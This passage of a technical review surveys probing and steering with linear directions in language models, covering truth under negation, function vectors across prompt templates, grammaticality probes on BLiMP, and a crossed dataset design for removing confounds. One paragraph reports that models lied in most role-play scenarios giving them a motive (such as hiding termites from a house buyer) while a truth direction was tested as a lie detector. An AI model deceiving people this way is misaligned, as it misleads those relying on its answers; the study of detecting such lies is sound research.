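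Training on statements together with their opposites made the probes more accurate on other datasets. When the training statements were about cities, most of the gain was on negated statements about Spanish words, so the probes had mainly become better at handling "not". Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, even though the other datasets don't resemble number comparisons. In the two bigger models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison classified over 95% of the Spanish statements correctly.

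Steering gave a less tidy result. Marks and Tegmark showed the model a Spanish statement to label as true or false, then added the direction to false statements and subtracted it from true ones. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model labelled a false statement "true" as confidently as it did a genuinely true one, or the reverse. These are the scores for the difference of means:

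| Direction from | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Including opposite statements helped for cities. For numbers, it made almost no difference in the 70B model and clearly hurt in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it. Vector length may be part of the reason. They added the difference of means without rescaling it, and if the directions for "larger" and "smaller" are nearly opposite in the 13B model, their average is a short vector, so adding it changes the model's activations only slightly.

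The last row of the table is a baseline from probes trained on 10,000 pieces of non-factual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one. These probes did well on Spanish words but worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements tend to be improbable, so a truth probe picks up more than how plausible the text is. The steering scores are weaker evidence, because Marks and Tegmark steered only on affirmative Spanish statements, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95 and a vector for "likely text" could look like a vector for truth. Steering on the negated Spanish statements would have been a harder test.

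### A direction whose sign flips

It was still unclear whether models have one truth direction or a separate one for each kind of statement. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, answered with an equation much like the toy case. They took six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and inventors, negated every statement with "not", and described each activation as

$$\hat a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

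The truth label $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and the polarity $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The dataset's average activation, $\mu$, includes the effect of the topic and whatever "not" adds by itself. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. The truth direction found from affirmative statements alone is therefore $t_G + t_P$, and the one found from negated statements alone is $t_G - t_P$.

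They fitted both vectors by least squares to layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model and tested them on topics they had left out. The general direction had an AUC close to one for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUC close to one for affirmative statements but close to zero for negated ones, so it separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly but in reverse. Models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA 2 families showed the same pattern.

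Any two vectors $a$ and $n$ can be split into a "general" part, half their sum, and a part that flips, half their difference, so the fit alone doesn't prove that there is a general truth direction. Even if $a$ and $n$ were unrelated and at right angles, half their sum would sort both kinds of statement correctly. Statements left out of the fit provide better evidence. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on $t_G$, with a threshold that depended on polarity, and it labelled 98% of the "larger" comparisons and 99% of the "smaller" ones correctly. These comparisons separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. The classifier also generalized to statements joined with "and" or "or" and to German translations.

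When they removed both directions from the activations, a linear classifier could still separate true from false city statements. A direction trained on the remaining activations for city statements and their negations failed on other topics. City statements evidently have their own features that correlate with truth, and a dataset built from the city template alone would mix those features into the truth direction, so they trained on equal numbers of statements from every topic.

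The plain difference of means is $2t_G$ according to the equation when the dataset has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. It reached 92.2% accuracy on unseen topics, close to the 93.9% of the paper's own classifier and the 94.6% of logistic regression. Balancing the dataset seems to account for most of this accuracy.

### Does the model matter more than the probe?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, repeated the test of negation on eight Llama models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on the negations of those statements. No probe succeeded on any of the six topics in Llama-2-7B or its chat version. The probes succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. From the chat version of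 Llama-2-13B onwards, the kind of probe made little difference. They conclude that earlier failures on negation were due more to the models than to the probing method.

They set a low bar for success, counting any AUC above 0.5. In the toy case, the affirmative direction ranks true negated statements above false ones whenever $|t|$ is greater than $|c|$, however small the margin. Success therefore means roughly that the general part is larger than the part that flips, which may still be large. The trend with capability agrees with what Marks and Tegmark saw across model sizes, but these models also differ in generation and training, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these differences matters.

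As a control, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights. Probes on a set of statements about animals then had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The probes on the trained model therefore hadn't simply built a direction from the differences between the sentences.

Other shared text can have an effect similar to that of "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, report that a simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct significantly changed the geometry of the truth directions and how well the probes generalized. They also found that the directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. Two templates might therefore appear to disagree at one layer because the direction has emerged for one template but not yet for the other.

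### Eight wordings of one task

Truth directions are unusually hard to transfer between templates, because negation reverses the relation between the words and the label. Transfer should be easier when the templates only rephrase the request. The largest test of this uses function vectors, which are directions for a task such as "give the opposite of this word". Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, computed each vector by averaging the final-token activations of prompts with correct worked examples and subtracting the average for prompts without any.

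The study covers 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task has eight templates in four styles. The templates for opposites include "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?". Nadaf took the vector from each template and applied it in each of the other seven. This gives 56 ordered pairs per task, 672 per model and 4,032 in all.

If a vector worked in its own template, it usually worked in the others. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on opposites was 73.8% in the vector's own template and 74.4% in the others. For past tenses it fell from 89.2% to 79.3%. English–Spanish translation had the largest drop, from 83.3% to 65.6%, which Nadaf attributes to a few templates that yielded weak vectors. Vectors transferred between different styles about as well as within a style. The best predictor of transfer was how well the vector worked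 in its own template, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. The cosine between two templates' vectors added very little, explaining at most another 1.1% of the variance in transfer accuracy after accounting for the task.

These results are encouraging for work with a single template, with two reservations. First, every template contains a keyword such as "antonym" that names the task, so the vector may only have to make the model act on what the test prompt already says. Second, only one side of the subtraction contains worked examples, so the two sides differ in more than the task. Part of the vector could be a general push to reply with a single word, like the examples, which would help in any template. Applying the vector for plurals to the prompts for opposites would show how large that part is.

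### Open questions, French and multiple choice

Changing the form of the answer alters a prompt more than changing its wording does. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven relations between words, such as opposite, category and plural, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each relation in each format and tested four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

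Their function vectors are sums of the outputs of the attention heads that most affect the answer, as identified by activation patching, rather than differences of means. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Within one format, vectors for different relations pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B.

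The question format also affected steering. One test prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French and then gave the word "salty". Without steering, the model favoured the French translation. The vector from open-ended English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions made the beginnings of French words more likely, and the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

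The model could still have a single idea of "opposite" that it uses in every format, despite these cosines. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part and a relation part, all at right angles to each other, and the format part makes up 90% of the squared length. Two relations in one format then have a cosine of 0.9, and one relation in two formats has a cosine of 0.1, which is about what Opiełka and colleagues found. They summed activations without subtracting anything, so the format part remained. Subtracting the average vector of all seven relations within each format would remove it, just as matched frames cancel in a difference of means, and the bracket should disappear with it. If the remaining vectors for a relation still pointed in different directions across formats, that would be evidence that format and relation interact.

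They also looked for attention heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format. For each head, they computed the cosines between its outputs on all pairs of prompts and checked whether these were higher when the two prompts shared a relation. The 20 heads with the best scores included at most four of the 20 that patching had found. They call the sum of the new heads' outputs a concept vector. It raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 percentage points when it came from English questions, 54 when it came from French questions and 35 when it came from multiple-choice questions. The effect held across formats, but concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors from a matching format, and they did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

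### Seven prompt types

Braun and colleagues used seven types of prompt for behaviours, with the 36 multiple-choice datasets and the Llama 2 chat model mentioned earlier. Each type combines one or more of three components: a filled-in answer letter, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples.

The low cosines between the resulting vectors arise partly because the activations were read at different positions. When the prompt includes the answer letter, Braun and colleagues read the activation at that letter. Otherwise, they read it at the last token before the answer, while the model is still selecting one. Vectors from three very similar prompt types with a letter had cosines of 0.61 to 0.86 with each other, compared with 0.32 to 0.44 among the types without a letter. The researchers suggest that producing an answer and producing whatever follows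 it require different computations.

They tested all the vectors on the same plain questions. Every prompt type shifted the answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly the best, but with each type, steering moved 29% to 43% of individual answers the wrong way. The types also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, which suggests reliability depends more on the behaviour and its questions than on the prompt. As in Nadaf's study, a low cosine similarity between two vectors did not mean one of them would fail.

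The agreement among pair differences within a dataset was more informative. In the six datasets that were easiest to steer, most pair differences pointed roughly along the steering vector. In the six hardest, they were scattered and some were at right angles to it. Higher agreement went with larger effects and with fewer answers that moved the wrong way. So did a better separation of the two groups along the vector, which Braun and colleagues measured by

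$$d' = \frac{|m^+ - m^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the groups' average positions along the vector and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations. *What Can We Actually Steer?* seems to contradict this, because it found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. But it measured the size of the gap between the groups and ignored their spread. A gap of 4 with a standard deviation of 4 gives a $d'$ of 1, while a gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives a $d'$ of 4. The two studies also scored steering differently, one by answer choices and the other by ratings of how strongly a trait showed in the output.

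In his thesis, Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable when a single line does not approximate the behaviour's representation well. That is plausible, but agreement also falls when the questions in a dataset vary a lot in ways unrelated to the behaviour. All of this evidence comes from one model and multiple-choice questions.

### A contaminated estimate, or no single direction?

When a direction fails in a new template, the model may still have a single direction for the concept, but the estimate from the first template was poor because something else changed along with the label. Alternatively, the model may encode the concept differently in the two templates, in which case a better dataset would not produce one direction for both.

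Adding templates is a partial test. Suppose that each template's direction consists of a shared part with squared length $V$ and a part of its own with squared length $U$, and that the templates' own parts are unrelated. The average direction of $k$ templates then has an expected cosine with the direction from a new template of about

$$\frac{V}{\sqrt{(V+U)(V+U/k)}}$$

If $V$ and $U$ are equal, this value rises from 0.5 with one template to 0.63 with four, and levels off at 0.71 as more are added. If there is no shared part, it stays near zero no matter how many templates are added. A rising curve shows that the templates share something, though that could be a confound.

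A more useful test is to vary the suspected confound independently of the label within each template. If directions from two templates disagreed before this change but agree after it, the confound had contaminated the original estimates. If they still disagree, and each steers the model only in its own template, the second interpretation becomes more likely. The comparison should use activations from the same token position and test several layers. Otherwise, it may only reproduce the differences that Poulis and colleagues and Braun and colleagues describe.

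For truth under negation, contamination is the better explanation in the more capable models, because the general direction also works on statements it was not fitted to. One could test what the flipping part, $t_P$, encodes with text that is neither true nor false, such as lists that pair "Paris" with "France" or with "Egypt". If $t_P$ separates the matching lists from the mismatched ones, it encodes association; otherwise, it may be part of how the model represents truth. Bürger and colleagues leave interventions on their two directions to future work.

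The same sentences give opposite directions in one model and a common direction in another, so the dataset can't be the only cause. A weaker model might have the same truth direction along with a stronger association, or it might have no general representation of truth, and these two readings are hard to tell apart. It is still unclear which one applies to the behaviours that Braun studied.

Even a direction that holds in every template may fail outside them. In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) warn against assuming that a model's behaviour on minimal pairs predicts its behaviour elsewhere. They discuss tests that compare the probabilities of two sentences, mainly in machine translation. A translation model may give the wrong sentence of a pair the higher score even though it would never write either one, and the test then shows a fault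 that doesn't occur in use. They ask that researchers have a good reason to expect the fault they test for, and that the test sentences resemble what the model will meet in practice. To make the sentences more realistic in this way, they recommend building pairs from machine-generated text.

A truth direction meant to catch lies should be tested on answers that the model wrote itself. Bürger and colleagues did this with role-plays, such as an estate agent who has to sell a house with termites. The difference-of-means direction from their templated statements correctly classified 90.5% of 104 clear lies and honest replies. But the model lied in most of the scenarios that gave it a reason to, and they recorded only six honest replies in those scenarios. The direction classified all six correctly, which is encouraging, but six replies are too few to rule out that it partly detects whether the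 model has a reason to lie.

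## What do benchmark minimal pairs show about a grammaticality direction?

Grammar benchmarks allow a demanding test of transfer because their templates change different words. One BLiMP template swaps "store" and "stores", another swaps "him" and "himself", and a third replaces "clearly" with "ever". If a direction from the first template also separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the other two, it can't be just the difference between singular and plural nouns. Li and Kim ran the fullest version of this test, using mass-mean probes in 25 models.

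### Three reading positions and one correction

Li and Kim recorded final-layer activations at up to three positions in each sentence: the critical word, the token before it (the pre-critical position), and the final punctuation. In the pair "These dogs like to jump." and "*These dogs likes to jump.", the critical word is "like" or "likes", because no grammatical continuation is possible after "likes". The pre-critical token is "dogs". BLiMP marks the critical word in only 40 of its 67 paradigms (Li and Kim call these paradigms "datasets"). In the others, they recorded activations only at the final punctuation.

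The pre-critical position is a control because no error has occurred yet, so a probe should fail there. For pairs like the one about dogs, the probe must fail at that position, since the sentences are identical up to "dogs". Pairs like "The cat eats mice" and "*The cats eats mice" make the control informative, because "cat" and "cats" already differ before either sentence contains an error.

Before fitting a probe, Li and Kim subtracted from each activation the average of all activations at the same token, so that the probe couldn't rely on the identity of that token. How much signal survives this centring depends on how evenly a word occurs in the two groups. Suppose that the activation at word $w$ is a vector typical of the word, plus $g$ in good sentences and minus $g$ in bad ones. Let $f_w$ be the word's share of all readings, and $p_w$ the proportion of its occurrences that are in good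 sentences. If half of the sentences are good, the difference of means after centring is

$$\theta = 2g\sum_w f_w \cdot 4p_w(1-p_w)$$

A word contributes fully if it is equally common in good and bad sentences, but contributes nothing if it occurs only in bad ones, because its average then already includes the error. Centring would therefore reduce the "happy"-minus-"sad" direction to zero for a template with one word per pole. BLiMP's agreement pairs retain a signal after centring because the same word forms occur in both good and bad sentences.

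Centring doesn't remove information about earlier words, so the activation at the full stop may still encode that the previous word was "himself".

### What counts as success

Li and Kim fitted each probe on 1,600 sentences, tested it on others, and usually repeated this 100 times with new samples. They compared it with null probes, fitted the same way but with shuffled labels. A probe succeeded if its average accuracy was significantly above that of the null probes and at least 5% higher. With 100 repetitions even a tiny advantage can be significant, so the 5% margin matters more. They chose that margin because at the pre-critical position, where there should be nothing to find, the difference in accuracy between the probes and the null probes ranged from −2.62% to 1.65%.

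Shuffled labels show what accuracy to expect by chance, but they don't control for confounds. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to sentence length as well as to grammaticality, so a probe that relied entirely on length would also beat the null probes.

Li and Kim first fitted probes on LI-Adger, the collection of linguists' hand-written sentences, and tested them on BLiMP. The probes succeeded on 9 of the 67 BLiMP datasets (13.4%) in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 63 (94.0%) in Qwen3-14B. In every model except Pythia-14m, they succeeded on at least 27. These results are hard to attribute to a template, because LI-Adger mixes many kinds of error and comes from a different source than BLiMP.

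The probes are much less accurate than one might expect from these success rates. In five of the strongest models, the successful English probes had an average accuracy of 66.6%, so the readings for good and bad sentences overlap heavily. If both sets of readings are roughly normal with equal spread, their averages are only about 0.86 standard deviations apart along the direction.

Comparing the two sentences in a pair is easier than classifying single sentences, because whatever the frame adds to both scores cancels out. Li and Kim counted how often the probe scored the good sentence higher, and compared the result with the usual method of comparing string probabilities. Depending on the model, the probe did between 13.4 points worse and 6.89 points better than string probability. Larger models tended to do better with the probe.

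### From one kind of error to another

Li and Kim fitted a probe on each of the 40 datasets with a marked critical word and tested it on all 40. They repeated this at each reading position, which gave 1,600 training-test combinations per position and model. All 25 models showed a signal at the critical word and at the final punctuation, and none showed one at the pre-critical position. At the final punctuation, the proportion of successful combinations ranged from 7.81% in Pythia-14m to 94.38% in Llama-3.1-8B.

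When Li and Kim left out all tests within the same phenomenon, such as from one agreement dataset to another, the success rate fell by only 4.06% on average at the critical word and 2.20% at the end. A direction that worked only for its own kind of error would have failed on most combinations of datasets. Accuracy depended more on the phenomenon than the success rate did. Probes were 14.0% more accurate within a phenomenon than across phenomena at the critical word, and 6.64% at the end.

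At least part of each direction is therefore specific to the kind of error. This part may be larger at the critical word because the activation there still contains a lot of information about the word itself, such as whether it is a verb or a reflexive pronoun. By the full stop, the model may have merged this information with the rest of the sentence. More combinations succeeded at the final position, but successful probes at the critical word were more accurate.

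### Length, vocabulary and probability

Datasets on the same phenomenon also tend to have similar sentences, which might explain why probes work better within a phenomenon. Li and Kim therefore measured how similar each pair of datasets was in sentence length, vocabulary and average activations. All three explained some of the differences in accuracy, but after they controlled for these similarities, the estimated accuracy was still well above that of the null probes.

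However, these measures compare the good sentences of one dataset with those of another, while the direction would be affected by the length difference between good and bad sentences within a dataset. A direction that tracks length transfers between two datasets if the bad sentences are longer in both, but ranks the second dataset backwards if they are longer in one and shorter in the other. This could be checked directly by testing whether probes transfer better between datasets whose length differences have the same sign.

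Sentence length can't explain most of the successes, because only nine of Vázquez Martínez and colleagues' BLiMP rules compared length alone, while the best model's probe succeeded on 63 datasets. No other single rule on their list would work across that many datasets either. A confound can explain transfer between two datasets only if it separates good from bad sentences in both, and in the same direction.

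String probability is a more serious candidate because, in every dataset, models usually give the good sentence of a pair the higher probability. Li and Kim tested it by reversing the link between grammaticality and probability. They took good sentences from the least probable 20% of sentences outside the test dataset, and bad sentences from the most probable 20%. A probe trained on these sentences would rank ordinary pairs backwards if it detected only probability. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, and in some models it rose. Strengthening the usual link instead also made little difference.

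This is the most convincing of their controls because they changed the suspected confound and kept the labels. It may also control for length. If they ranked the sentences by total probability rather than average probability per token, the improbable sentences would mostly be long. The good sentences in the reversed data would then be longer than the bad ones, and a direction that tracked length would have reversed too.

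Tests in other languages provide further evidence against lexical leakage. Li and Kim fitted probes in five models on English sentences and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. In the two Llama models, these probes succeeded only slightly less often than probes fitted on the test language, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B they succeeded far less often. Where transfer succeeds, the direction can't depend on particular English words, because most of them don't occur in the test sentences.

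### Grammatical errors or anything odd?

People find some sentences strange for reasons other than grammar, such as describing an impossible event. Li and Kim collected 26 datasets on such properties. Six contrast events of different plausibility, nine contain grammatical sentences that people had rated for qualities like imageability, and eleven are true-or-false datasets from Marks and Tegmark. Grammaticality probes succeeded on these datasets in 11.2% of cases, and probes for the other properties succeeded on grammar in 11.5%, compared with an average success rate of 55.9% between grammar datasets.

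The gap is large but may exaggerate how separate the properties are. A grammaticality probe could fail on an imageability dataset because the two directions are unrelated or because the model's final layer has no readable direction for imageability. To distinguish these cases, we need to know how well an imageability probe does on held-out sentences from its own dataset. The successes were also concentrated in a few datasets, so the averages understate the overlap in those datasets.

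SCaMP, another suite of grammar contrasts, allows a more direct test of the role of plausibility. Each dataset has a plausible version and an implausible one, in which even the grammatical sentences combine verbs with unsuitable nouns. A direction for general oddness should do badly on the implausible version, because both sentences of a pair are odd. Li and Kim fitted probes on plausible sentences, and the probes' accuracy was only 1.06 points lower on average on implausible ones. The largest average drop for any model was 4.34 points. Probes that succeeded on a plausible dataset also succeeded on its implausible version about 90% of the time.

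To test whether the grammaticality direction still separates good from bad sentences without the overlap, Li and Kim used a method they call boundary tilting. They subtracted the direction's component along another direction $\varphi$ and tested the remainder on grammar again. In one version $\varphi$ was the average direction of all 26 other datasets, and in another it was the one most similar to the grammaticality direction. The tilted probes did about as well as the original ones, except in some of the smaller models. As a control, Li and Kim used the average of 26 grammaticality directions as $\varphi$, and the probes could no longer distinguish good from bad sentences.

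The control confirms that the subtraction can destroy a probe, but the test isn't very sensitive to a small overlap. If $\varphi$ has a cosine of 0.3 with the grammaticality direction, subtracting it shortens the direction by only about 5%. Each version of the test also removes just one of the 26 directions, and each of them could overlap with grammaticality in a different way. Removing all 26 together would be a harder test. Even so, neither plausibility nor truth seems to account for much of what these probes detect.

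### Learning grammar from damaged sentences

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Yingshan Susan Wang, Linlu Qiu and colleagues fitted probes on ordinary sentences and randomly damaged copies instead of benchmark pairs. They took 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, and made a damaged copy of each usable one. A script inserted one to five random words, deleted one to five words, or shuffled five neighbouring tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 94% of a sample of damaged sentences to be ungrammatical.

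They trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the last token and chose the layer that worked best on held-out sentences of the same kind. They then tested the probe on BLiMP, without having trained it on any benchmark pairs. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. AUC compares randomly chosen good and bad sentences, while pair accuracy compares the two sentences in a pair. For string probability, they used the average log-probability per token.

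| Phenomenon | AUC, probability | AUC, probe | Pair accuracy, probability | Pair accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("that store") | 0.63 | 0.96 | 93% | 99% |
| Subject and verb | 0.61 | 0.86 | 83% | 95% |
| Reflexives ("herself", "itself") | 0.65 | 0.93 | 99% | 98% |
| Words like "ever" | 0.59 | 0.81 | 71% | 91% |
| Ellipsis | 0.59 | 0.67 | 82% | 74% |
| All of BLiMP | 0.58 | 0.79 | 75% | 88% |

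The difference between the two measures gives a rough idea of how much each score depends on the frame. Suppose that the scores are normally distributed, that the averages of good and bad sentences are $d$ standard deviations apart, and that the scores of partners have a correlation of $\rho$. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{pair accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

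where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The values for all of BLiMP give a $\rho$ of about 0.91 for probability and 0.53 for the probe. By this estimate, around nine tenths of the variation in string probability comes from what partners share, such as their subject and verb. For the probe it is about half, which is why the probe is so much better at judging sentences on their own.

Random damage has its own confounds. The original sentences may be more familiar to the model, as in RuBLiMP, and an inserted word can end up after the full stop, which identifies the damaged sentence. Neither confound would help a direction separate the pairs in BLiMP, because a script generated both sentences and partners have the same final punctuation. Insertions lengthen sentences and deletions shorten them, so their effects on average length largely cancel, although random insertions may include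 rare words that take several tokens.

Implausibility is harder to exclude, because random words make a sentence nonsensical as well as ungrammatical. Wang, Qiu and colleagues therefore tested the probe on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe was worse than string probability at picking the plausible sentence. Its scores also correlated only modestly with string probability, with rank correlations between 0.23 and 0.31 on BLiMP for the six models, though this doesn't rule out that the probe partly uses probability. Their design excludes template and vocabulary confounds better than fitting on a BLiMP dataset does, but Li and Kim control for probability more directly.

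Probes seem to find related information with either kind of training data. When Wang, Qiu and colleagues trained probes on BLiMP instead, the probes separated originals from damaged copies with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. The errors in BLiMP are much subtler than a random word in the middle of a sentence, so transfer from BLiMP to damaged copies is probably easier than the reverse.

### When similar pairs change the same words

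In an earlier study, *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared individual pair differences without fitting a probe. They ran 150,000 English, Chinese and Russian pairs through 104 models. For each pair, they subtracted the bad sentence's activation from the good one's. They then computed the cosine between the results for different pairs, which they call linguistic similarity. They reasoned that the subtraction cancels everything except the grammatical phenomenon, because the two sentences in a pair are otherwise identical.

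The differences within pairs were much more similar when the pairs came from the same paradigm than when they came from different ones. This gap roughly halved when Zhou and colleagues grouped the paradigms into broader phenomena, and roughly halved again when they grouped them into fields such as syntax and morphology. They conclude that the models' representations match linguists' detailed categories well and the broad ones less well.

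Their own examples suggest a simpler explanation for much of this. One published case of high similarity compares these pairs:

- "Stephanie imagined that Omar respected her" and "*Stephanie imagined that Omar respected herself"
- "Beth thinks that Ronald hates her" and "*Beth thinks that Ronald hates herself"

Both differences contain "her" minus "herself", so they would be similar even in a model that did not represent when to use a reflexive. In another case, both pairs swap "herself" for "itself". In the Chinese examples with high similarity, every bad sentence has an added question particle. Paradigms often reuse the same few words, so lexical leakage alone would produce high similarity within a paradigm and lower similarity between paradigms.

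The reading position may make this worse. Zhou and colleagues read activations at the third token from the end. If a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker follow the pronoun, that token is the changed word itself. They didn't centre the activations by token. They found only a weak correlation between their measure and the similarity of the sentences' meanings, but they computed meaning from the grammatical sentences alone, so this comparison doesn't control for the words that differ within each pair. They acknowledge that the benchmarks may violate the assumption that only one phenomenon differs.

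Pairs from different languages can't as easily share a word swap, and their similarities were tiny. For reflexives, the average cosine between English and Chinese pairs was 0.049. For words like "ever", English pairs had a cosine of 0.01783 with the matching Chinese phenomenon and 0.01780 with an unrelated one.

Such low values don't contradict Li and Kim's results. Suppose that a shared grammaticality component makes up 5% of the squared length of each paradigm's direction, and that the remainders are unrelated across paradigms. The directions of any two paradigms then have a cosine of 0.05. In the average of 67 paradigms' directions, however, the unrelated parts mostly cancel, and the shared component makes up about 78% of the squared length. Comparing two paradigms at a time is therefore a poor way to find a weak common direction, but a probe fitted on a mixture of many contrasts can recover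 it.

### Does the direction affect what the model predicts?

Li and Kim used probes to read grammaticality from activations, but they didn't add or remove the direction to see whether the model's behaviour changed. The closest experiment is by Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They again took a difference of means, this time for each feature, by subtracting its average value in good BLiMP sentences from its average in bad ones. They then set the features with the largest differences to zero.

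If these features detected errors and lowered the sentence's probability, removing them should make bad sentences more probable and leave the probability of good ones unchanged. In most cases the bad sentences became more probable, but the probability of the good ones often changed too. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, the average log-probability rose by 0.26 for bad sentences and by 0.23 for good ones. Only one of the 13 phenomena, in one of the six models, met all three criteria with statistical significance.

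The result is less negative than this count suggests. One criterion requires the model to give the bad sentence the higher probability on average after the removal, which is hard for contrasts the model handles well. In GPT-2, the removal raised the probability of bad sentences more than that of good ones, or lowered it less, in 12 of the 13 phenomena. But the difference was often small, and Hardy and Padó had picked the layer for each phenomenon by how many criteria it met. Features that mainly respond to errors may exist, but these experiments didn't cleanly separate them from features for general fluency.

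In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) located the units in seven models that respond most to each of BLiMP's 67 contrasts. These units causally supported the models' performance, and different kinds of agreement shared many of them. At least for agreement, this fits Li and Kim's finding that probes transfer between datasets. But units that help a model choose the right verb form need not represent whether a finished sentence is grammatical.

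A clear grammatical signal can also have less influence on a model's predictions than it seems to. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) studied attention heads that specialize in grammatical relations, such as those that attend from a verb to its subject. When these heads were forced to attend to a different noun, the models' predictions still agreed more with the real subject. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found across 32 models that the accuracy of probes for sentence structure didn't predict the models' accuracy on BLiMP. Those probes recover which words depend on which, so the finding doesn't directly apply to grammaticality probes.

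Steering with Li and Kim's directions would not settle the question, because they come from the final layer. The model computes next-word scores from this layer with a fixed linear step, sometimes after a rescaling. Adding a vector there would raise and lower the scores of roughly the same words in every sentence, whether or not the sentence contained an error. An informative intervention has to happen earlier, so that later layers can process the change. Middle layers are a natural place to start, because the probes of Wang, Qiu and colleagues generally worked best there.

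## How can leaked confounds be detected and removed?

Confounds are easiest to remove before we compute the direction, because a script can still generate any missing sentences. Suppose we want a direction for happiness, read at the full stop, and suspect that particular mood words, negation, sentence length or the sentence pattern might leak into it.

### A small happy/sad dataset

1. Choose many pairs of opposite words, such as "happy" and "sad", "cheerful" and "gloomy", or "joyful" and "miserable". Match the two lists on frequency and register.
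2. Run the words through the model's own tokenizer, inside a full sentence, and keep only the pairs with equal token counts.
3. Put either "now" or "not" before the mood word. If both are single tokens, negated and affirmative sentences have the same length.
4. Use at least two sentence patterns, each in a short and a long version.
5. Set aside some word pairs and one sentence pattern for testing.

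The result contains sentences like these:

- "The chef is now happy."
- "The chef is not gloomy."
- "Everyone can tell that the nurse is now miserable."
- "After a long week at the hospital, the nurse is not cheerful."

Combining eight word pairs, ten people, "now" and "not", and two patterns in two lengths gives 640 minimal pairs. Both members of a pair have the same pattern and length, so neither property differs between the groups. Varying pattern and length across pairs is still useful because it averages out some interactions and shows whether the direction depends on either property.

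### What the crossed average cancels

Step 3 makes this a crossed design, in which every value of the concept occurs equally often with every value of the possible confound. The word "happy" then appears in as many sad sentences as happy ones. In the table, $z$ is the mood, $q$ is $+1$ for "now" and $-1$ for "not", and the product $zq$ is $+1$ for the word "happy" and $-1$ for "sad".

| Sentence | Mood $z$ | Polarity $q$ | Mood word $zq$ |
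|---|---|---|---|
| The chef is now happy. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The chef is not sad. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The chef is now sad. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| The chef is not happy. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Each activation is then

$$h = b + g(x) + z\,m + q\,n + zq\,w$$

where $b + g(x)$ comes from the frame, $m$ from the mood, $n$ from "now" or "not", and $w$ from the mood word. In each mood group, $q$ and $zq$ both average to zero, so

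$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = 2m$$

The affirmative sentences alone would give $2(m + w)$, which mixes the mood with the word. The same four averages also give directions for the confounds. Subtracting negated sentences from affirmative ones gives $2n$, and subtracting sentences with "sad" from sentences with "happy" gives $2w$.

The cancellation requires cells of equal size. If 80% of the happy sentences but only 50% of the sad ones are affirmative, $0.6(n + w)$ remains in the difference. When a filter has removed sentences unevenly, one can average each cell first and then weight the four averages equally.

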